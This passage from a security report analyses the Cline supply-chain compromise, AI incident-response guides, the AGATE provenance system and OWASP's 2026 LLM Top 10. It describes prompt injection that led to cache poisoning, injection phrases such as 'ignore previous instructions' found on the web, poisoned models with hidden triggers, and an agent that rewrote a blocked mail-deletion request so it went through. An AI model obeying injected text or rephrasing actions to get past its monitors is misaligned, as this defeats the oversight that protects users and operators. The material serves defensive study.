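| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw; Cline removes the bot within 30 minutes and starts replacing its keys |
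| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that they hold working Cline keys; Khan forwards the message to Cline |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old keys |
| 17 February, 11:26 | Someone publishes version 2.3.0 with an old npm token |
| 17 February, 11:40 | StepSecurity's monitor flags the release |
| 17 February, 19:23 | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
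| 17 February, 19:30 | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |
| 19 February | The advisory appears in GitHub's reviewed database |

Cline had a private reporting form and a security address, but for 39 days nobody acted on what arrived there. The 30-minute response on 9 February showed that the fix was easy. Cline would probably have prevented the theft if it had removed the bot and replaced its keys in early January, since the suspicious failures began only at the end of that month. Cline has accepted that its response was too slow and is setting deadlines for handling reports.

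Khan's article could have given attackers the method, but it probably didn't cause the theft. The bot stayed online for at most half an hour after the article appeared, and Cline removed the cache from its release jobs the same day.

The failed nightly jobs were another missed warning. They showed a rare symptom of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had written and released. He noticed it because he was checking Cline's public build records. An alert for unusual failures in jobs that hold publishing keys would have given Cline a reason to replace those keys two weeks before the unauthorised release.

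### Revoking the wrong key

Cline replaced the keys for the two extension stores, but for npm its staff deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not display the exposed one.

The anonymous message on 10 February gave Cline a second chance. Cline replied the next day that the old tokens no longer worked and that an audit had found no unauthorised releases. The audit compared all 41 published npm versions with the source code. The comparison was good evidence that nobody had published a bad version yet, but it couldn't show whether a stolen token still worked.

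The missing control was a check that the old token had been revoked. An operator can try the token and confirm that the registry rejects it, or compare its fingerprint with that of the deleted token. Cline now requires a check of this kind. It would have taken a few minutes on 9 February and was probably the easiest of the missed controls.

### Fourteen minutes to detect, eight hours to withdraw

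Version 2.3.0 differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added installation script, which installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that runs on the user's machine. StepSecurity's monitor flagged the release after 14 minutes because it came from a user account instead of Cline's build job, had no build provenance and contained the new script.

Cline published a clean version 7 hours and 43 minutes after that alert. Neither Cline nor Likhith says when Cline learned of the bad release, so the delay could be because Cline noticed late, acted slowly or both. The attacker published the bad release at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time. Automatically notifying Cline's on-call staff of every new version, with an alarm for any that didn't match a release job, could have shortened the delay.

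StepSecurity counted about 4,000 downloads of the bad version. *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) gives 418,545 downloads of Cline's package for the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Downloads therefore continued at close to the normal rate, which suggests few users heard a warning in time. If downloads were evenly spaced, withdrawing the release after 14 minutes would have limited them to about 115. Downloads include automated builds, so they don't measure how many people the release affected. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

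Plate found that the bad version could still be downloaded after Cline had flagged it. Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so the advisory told users to check for it and uninstall it separately.

Security companies disagreed about the danger. Likhith describes OpenClaw as a persistent back door with access to files and passwords. Plate compares the attack to a prank and rates its impact as low because the script never started OpenClaw's background service. Plate's assessment fits the script better, and the advisory also rates the severity as low. But the harm was low because of what the attacker chose to install, and the same script could have run any program with the user's permissions.

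### What build provenance did and didn't do

Cline had already set up trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived credential from a particular GitHub job. This method needs no permanent token, which could be stolen or left unrevoked. But as far as Plate could tell from the package data, Cline had also left the older token method switched on, against npm's advice. npm therefore accepted the release without provenance, and the missing record raised an alarm but did not block the release. Cline now publishes to npm only through trusted publishing.

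The alarm worked because the release departed from the package's usual publishing process. Likhith writes that every earlier legitimate release had come through trusted publishing, and Plate shows a nightly version with a provenance record. A missing record would be a much weaker warning sign for a package that publishes them only sometimes.

Users can check for provenance before installing a package, but Plate considers this practical only for packages they choose themselves. Those packages bring in hundreds or thousands of others, so Plate wants package managers to be able to refuse a version that lacks provenance when earlier versions had it. StepSecurity sells a simpler check that by default blocks versions less than two days old from entering a customer's code. This would have blocked Cline 2.3.0, but a waiting period also delays urgent security fixes.

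Provenance might not have revealed the attack if the attacker had altered a release inside the nightly job instead of stealing a token. Cline's own job would have built the package, so it could have carried a valid provenance record. Keeping the shared cache out of release jobs is a better protection against that kind of attack.

### Records that an investigator needs

In an ordinary security incident, responders can often replay the input, find the faulty code and show that a fix works. Microsoft points out that this approach fails with AI because the same prompt may produce different output when run again. If an injection succeeds 10% of the time, 20 test runs after an ineffective fix have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of all failing to reproduce it. Responders therefore need many test runs and a record of what the model produced during the incident.

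Two guides describe what to keep. OWASP's *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) comes from a panel of security experts. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts standard US government guidance to AI applications. Applied to a hijacked triage bot like Cline's, their main recommendations look like this:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Full prompt, including system prompt and retrieved text | Which words reached the model |
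| Identity behind each input | Who opened the issue, and what else they sent |
| Model version and raw output | What the model proposed |
| Tool calls and their arguments | Which commands the bot ran |
| An identifier shared across systems | Which later jobs the bot's actions affected |

The last record matters most for Cline. Even a complete log of the bot's prompts and commands would trace the attack only as far as the cache. To connect the hostile issue to the stolen token, an investigator would also need to know which job wrote each cache entry and which job loaded it.

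OWASP warns that prompts stored in logs may contain confidential information, and the Coalition for Secure AI advises developers to decide what to keep, and for how long, when they design the system. The logs also contain the attacker's text, so an investigator who asks a model to summarise them may expose that model to the same injection. The Coalition therefore suggests running such tools in isolation. A quarantined model would suit this task.

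### Switching off tools and removing poisoned data

Responders who rush to stop an attack can destroy the evidence of it. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends copying the logs, the model's configuration and any document store first, and then choosing a response that fits the application:

- For an agent, disable its tools or tighten the permissions they require.
- For an assistant with memory, isolate the affected session and reset the memory.
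- For an application that retrieves documents, quarantine the suspect source and check what else the search returns.

If each tool has its own off switch, operators can stop an assistant from sending mail or running code while it keeps answering questions. Cline could delete its triage bot because no user depended on it. A company whose customer service runs on an agent would need to build and test these switches before an incident.

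Replacing keys doesn't remove hostile text stored by the application, such as the instructions that CoSnitch planted in Copilot's memory. In the Coalition's procedure for poisoned memory, responders suspend access to the suspect entries, save a snapshot, compare the entries with earlier harmless ones, and then delete or relabel them. If the attack has changed how the agent plans, they also reset the agent. If the application keeps provenance labels on summaries and notes, responders could use them to find everything that came from a hostile document, even text that no longer contains its wording.

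The Coalition's sample procedure for prompt injection is weakest at its first step, in which software scans prompts, retrieved documents and agent settings for known attack patterns. If the scan finds none, the procedure ends. EchoLeak's email could have passed this scan because it was written as an ordinary request to a colleague. Suspicious effects, such as a tool call nobody requested or a release that no build job produced, should also trigger a response. At Cline, the clearest warnings came from failed jobs and the package registry, and nobody has reported that a scanner detected the injection.

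For the rest of the recovery, OWASP advises responders to list every place where the bad package is installed, replace any keys it could have reached, and compare the current software with signed versions they trust. Cline did much of this for its own releases after 17 February. It checked every version published across four distribution channels since the bot's introduction and found no other unauthorised release.

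### Rebuilding an attack from provenance records

Matching separate logs by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to connect the records automatically. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls in ordinary code, stores the reasons for each decision, and builds a graph that links inputs, actions, files and outputs.

In one example, a maintenance guide tells an agent to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into an internet address record. Reading the file and updating the record are both routine, but the value is really a password, and an outsider can read the record. An investigator with separate logs would see two actions that look harmless. The graph connects the file to the update and shows that the password left the system.

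The test of AGATE's records used 63 simulated attack scenarios, each run twice on each of two agent platforms, for 252 runs in all. Replay, which rebuilds the graph from stored events without running the model again, reproduced the original graph in all 63 scenarios on each platform. This doesn't show that the records are complete, because both graphs came from the same stored events and would both lack any event that AGATE never recorded.

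A better measure is how many of the expected steps appeared in the records. For the 53 scenarios with a known sequence of steps, AGATE captured 334 of 376 steps (89%) on one platform and 328 (87%) on the other. Some steps were missing because a policy had stopped the agent or because the test set-up hid them. Others happened where AGATE couldn't observe them. In a separate deployment, it missed an effect that occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished. It would have had the same problem with Cline's nightly job, because the job loaded the cache in a later run, outside the bot's session.

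AGATE can also block calls, with mixed results. In one test it blocked an agent's request to permanently delete mail, but the agent rewrote the request and the second attempt went through. It also blocked at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios. An operator could avoid those false alarms by using AGATE only to record, but would lose its protection.

### Whether response procedures shorten incidents

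There is little direct evidence that these procedures shorten incidents. Both guides tell organisations to measure their response times, and the Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly exercises, but neither guide compares teams that followed its advice with teams that didn't. Zhang and colleagues measured how completely AGATE records an attack. Their system rebuilt a graph from 5,033 events in 0.24 seconds, but that speed is weak evidence of how quickly a person would find the cause and stop the damage.

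By Cline's own timeline, an outside monitor that checked provenance found the bad release in 14 minutes, so automatic detection can be fast. Getting a clean version to users took nearly eight more hours, so fast detection by an outsider doesn't guarantee a fast response. The longest delay was the 39 days that Khan's report went unanswered, before any of the guides' technical procedures would have started.

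Researchers could run a fairly simple controlled test by giving two groups of responders the same simulated compromise. Only one group would have linked provenance records or a rehearsed plan, and the researchers would time how long each group took to find the hostile input and revoke the right key.

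## OWASP's record of 6,639 classified incidents

The Cline compromise probably began with a prompt injection and ended with a bad software package, so a database could reasonably file it under either heading. OWASP faced thousands of such choices when preparing the 2026 edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of the main security risks in programs built on language models. It published the list on 3 August (OWASP, 2026).

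### How votes and incidents made the ranking

In earlier editions, OWASP ranked the risks by practitioners' votes alone. For 2026 it also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Steve Wilson, who co-founded the project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that the team built classifiers to process the records. The classifiers sorted 6,639 of them (86%), and the rest lacked enough detail.

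The vote counts for 75% of the ranking and the incidents for 25%. OWASP reasons that one noisy year of data shouldn't override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners, but that a quarter of the weight is enough to move a risk up or down when the vote and the incidents differ widely.

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk and it tops the final list, but on incident counts alone it would have missed the top ten. Injections were not necessarily rare, though. If each record counts towards one category and at least ten other categories had at least as many records, prompt injection could still account for up to 6,639 ÷ 11 = 603 incidents, or 9%.

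A weighted average of ranks would not have kept prompt injection in first place. A risk that came first in the vote and eleventh in the record would score 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, behind the score of 2 for any risk that came second in both. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that the vote and the record fully agreed on sensitive information disclosure, which finished second. Prompt injection could still win if OWASP combined scores instead of ranks, but on a common scale its lead in the vote would have to be more than a third of its deficit in the record. Invicti says prompt injection stayed first mainly because of OWASP's explanation for its low count, which suggests that OWASP used some judgement as well as arithmetic. ReversingLabs, however, reports that the weighting determined every place.

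Misinformation went the other way. Voters put it near the bottom and the record put it near the top, and it finished seventh.

### Why the record contains so few injections

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP says that teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Companies do put in this effort. Gavish, for example, describes Google's defence of Workspace as continuous work on a problem that has no one-time solution.

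But effort of this kind can also add records. Vulnerability databases list flaws that researchers find, whether or not a criminal ever used them, and Microsoft 365 Copilot has several published flaws partly because so many people test it. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that few attacks succeed because defences are good. Low counts alone can't support Invicti's conclusion that they "mean the defenses are working", a stronger claim than OWASP makes.

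Another possibility is that successful injections go unreported. A victim of EchoLeak would have noticed little, and a company that finds an attack on its own assistant may keep quiet about it. New rules may not help much. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is …*, notes that Europe's newest reporting deadline, which took effect on 11 September, is not aimed at such attacks.

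The choice of databases could matter too. A vulnerability database mostly describes flaws in products that many customers share, so an injection against one company's own support bot may never get an entry. A database of AI harms will include many cases in which a model was wrong but nobody attacked it. The security company Mend.io, in its own *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, concludes from the misinformation gap that the most expensive failures have no attacker. OWASP's ranking doesn't show this, because it counts incidents and not their cost. The gap may only reflect that security staff focus on attackers, while one of the databases also covers failures without one.

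Finally, the classifiers may have filed injections under the harm they caused. Respan (2026), which sells testing tools, explains that OWASP's "excessive agency" covers damaging actions regardless of what made the model misbehave. An injection that makes an agent delete someone's mail fits that definition. EchoLeak could count as prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, or improper output handling, which now includes programs that automatically fetch images. A modest number of injections filed under other categories would change the ranking. If OWASP had filed 600 incidents under prompt injection, and 5% of the other 6,039 also began with an injection, the true count would be about 900.

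These explanations can all be partly right, but they predict different things:

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy defence | Compare attempts and successes in the logs of well-defended and poorly defended applications | Similar numbers of attempts, but far more successes where defences are poor |
| Under-reporting | Plant harmless injections at companies that agree to it, and count how many their staff notice and report | Many succeed and few reach any record |
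| Choice of databases | Rank the risks separately for each type of database | Injection ranks much higher in one than in the other |
| Classification | Have people relabel a random sample, noting both how each incident started and what harm it did | Many incidents in other categories started with an injection |

OWASP could run the last two tests on the records it already has. The classification test seems the most urgent because it takes little work and the categories overlap so much. Outsiders could attempt a similar recount with *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, an open dataset that maps incidents to OWASP's 2025 categories, though it will have its own gaps.

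### Injections on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tried to count attempts directly. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about injection. This left 12,075 injections, the source of the figure that Damianakis and Psounis cite. The injections appeared on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000 of the addresses searched, and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts.

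Site operators put 81% of the injections into their own pages, often in HTTP headers, which browsers receive but don't display. Comments and other posts by users accounted for less than 2%.

Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected servers and sorted the combined 15,387 by purpose, placing some in more than one group. The largest group, with 8,894, was meant to disrupt the model, usually through requests for gibberish. Instructions to AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material accounted for 4,093. A further 3,096 were meant to expose bots, 1,521 to promote a product, source or person, and only 13 to extract secrets or a system prompt.

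These injections rarely work. In 5,200 trials on 13 models, smaller models followed the injected instructions up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text. When the page kept its structure, the rate was 0.2% to 1.1%.

Google scanned several editions of the same archive, using Gemini to sort the matches and staff to check them. It found pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, plus a small number of injections meant to steal data or delete files. Hardly any used the advanced techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts, so this could be a rise from only 25 cases to 33.

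The two scans suggest a simpler reason for the low incident count: few capable attackers have been trying, at least on public web pages. Stopping text that asks a model for random numbers doesn't require a strong defence.

This is weaker evidence about the attacks that matter most to businesses. Both scans looked for telltale phrases, so they would have missed an email worded like EchoLeak's. They also covered public pages, not the mail, shared documents and support tickets that office assistants read. Neither measured live traffic, because a crawl counts a page once however many agents read it. Only operators can provide that data, by publishing how many suspected injections reached their assistants and how many changed what the assistants did.

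### How far the controls cover the ten risks

OWASP advises developers to design the system around a model so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, rather than trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Out-of-band controls are based on the same reasoning, so they fit some items on the list very well. The last column of this table is a rough judgement based on the cases above, not a rating by OWASP.

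| 2026 rank | 2025 rank | Risk | What goes wrong | Coverage by the controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer didn't intend | Good |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data reaches an unauthorised channel | Good |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The agent has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | Good |
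| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A model, dataset or software component is not what it claims to be | Partial |
| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data that shapes the model or that it retrieves | Slight |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up money or computing capacity | Slight |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A person or program acts on a credible but wrong answer | Slight |
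| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | Users extract the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text | Partial |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | An attacker exploits the search that picks text for the model | Partial |
| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program uses the model's output without checking it | Good |

Excessive agency is the best match. OWASP recommends letting only trusted code make changes, with the fewest permissions each operation needs, and GitHub Agentic Workflows largely follows this design. Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, objects in ReversingLabs that an agent's behaviour is new on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance, and that the industry should work on faster feedback instead of more gates. This is a good argument against relying on a review before release, but a weaker one against a policy check, which can block mail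 to outsiders without predicting the agent's behaviour.

Improper output handling fell five places in OWASP's list, even though OWASP widened the category to include chat windows that automatically fetch images. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both depended on that fault, so a developer who follows the list in order would reach it too late. Filters and structured output work well against it when they cover every format the display accepts.

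Labels deal with most forms of sensitive information disclosure. However, Respan notes that OWASP also counts leaks through response times, output length and cached results. FIDES and CaMeL do not check for leaks through response times.

SC Media reports that OWASP's advice is to assume users can discover hidden context and to keep passwords and tokens out of it. GitHub keeps keys out of it by putting them in separate containers. These controls don't stop a user from extracting the rest of the system prompt, but that matters little if nothing depends on its secrecy.

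Access permissions and labels also help with retrieval, since they limit what the search can return. The search compares embeddings, which are numerical representations of text. An attacker may be able to reconstruct text from its embedding, or infer what is in another customer's documents on a shared system. Keeping hostile instructions away from a planning model doesn't prevent these attacks, because they contain no instructions.

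Build provenance records cover software packages, which are only part of the supply chain. Developers also download models and adapters (small files that modify a model's behaviour), and the description on a download page doesn't prove where a file came from. Signatures and file hashes can show that nobody has altered a file since its publisher signed it.

They can't show that the publisher trained the model honestly. A poisoned model may behave normally until a trigger appears, so it will pass routine tests, and a red team that doesn't know the trigger will probably miss the poisoning. Policy checks still apply to such a model because they don't depend on why it misbehaves. CaMeL's fixed plan helps less because the design trusts the privileged model that writes the program.

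Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, and the controls hardly address it. Limiting the number of requests is not enough, because an attacker can trigger expensive computation with each one at almost no cost to themselves. A cap of 100 requests an hour allows $1 of spending if each costs a cent, but $200 if the attacker can make each one cost $2. One of the injections Google found sent AI agents to a page that never stopped loading, and a quarantined model could get stuck there as easily as any other. The remedies are timeouts, spending caps and limits on the number of steps an agent may take. Some security controls add to the problem, as Progent does by making extra model calls.

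Misinformation is the largest gap in these defences, given how high it ranks in the incident record. A provenance label records where a statement came from, not whether it is true, and a model can be wrong even when its input contains no hostile text. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that invents a security flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer then spends three hours looking for the flaw. GitHub's checks on type, number and destination would let that ticket through if the workflow allowed new issues.

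OWASP recommends basing answers on authoritative, current sources and verifying claims before acting on them. Asking the user to approve an action helps only if the user checks the facts behind it. Tight permissions limit the damage from a wrong answer. If an assistant that can only file tickets reports a flaw that doesn't exist, it may waste an engineer's time, but it can't change the live system to fix the supposed flaw.
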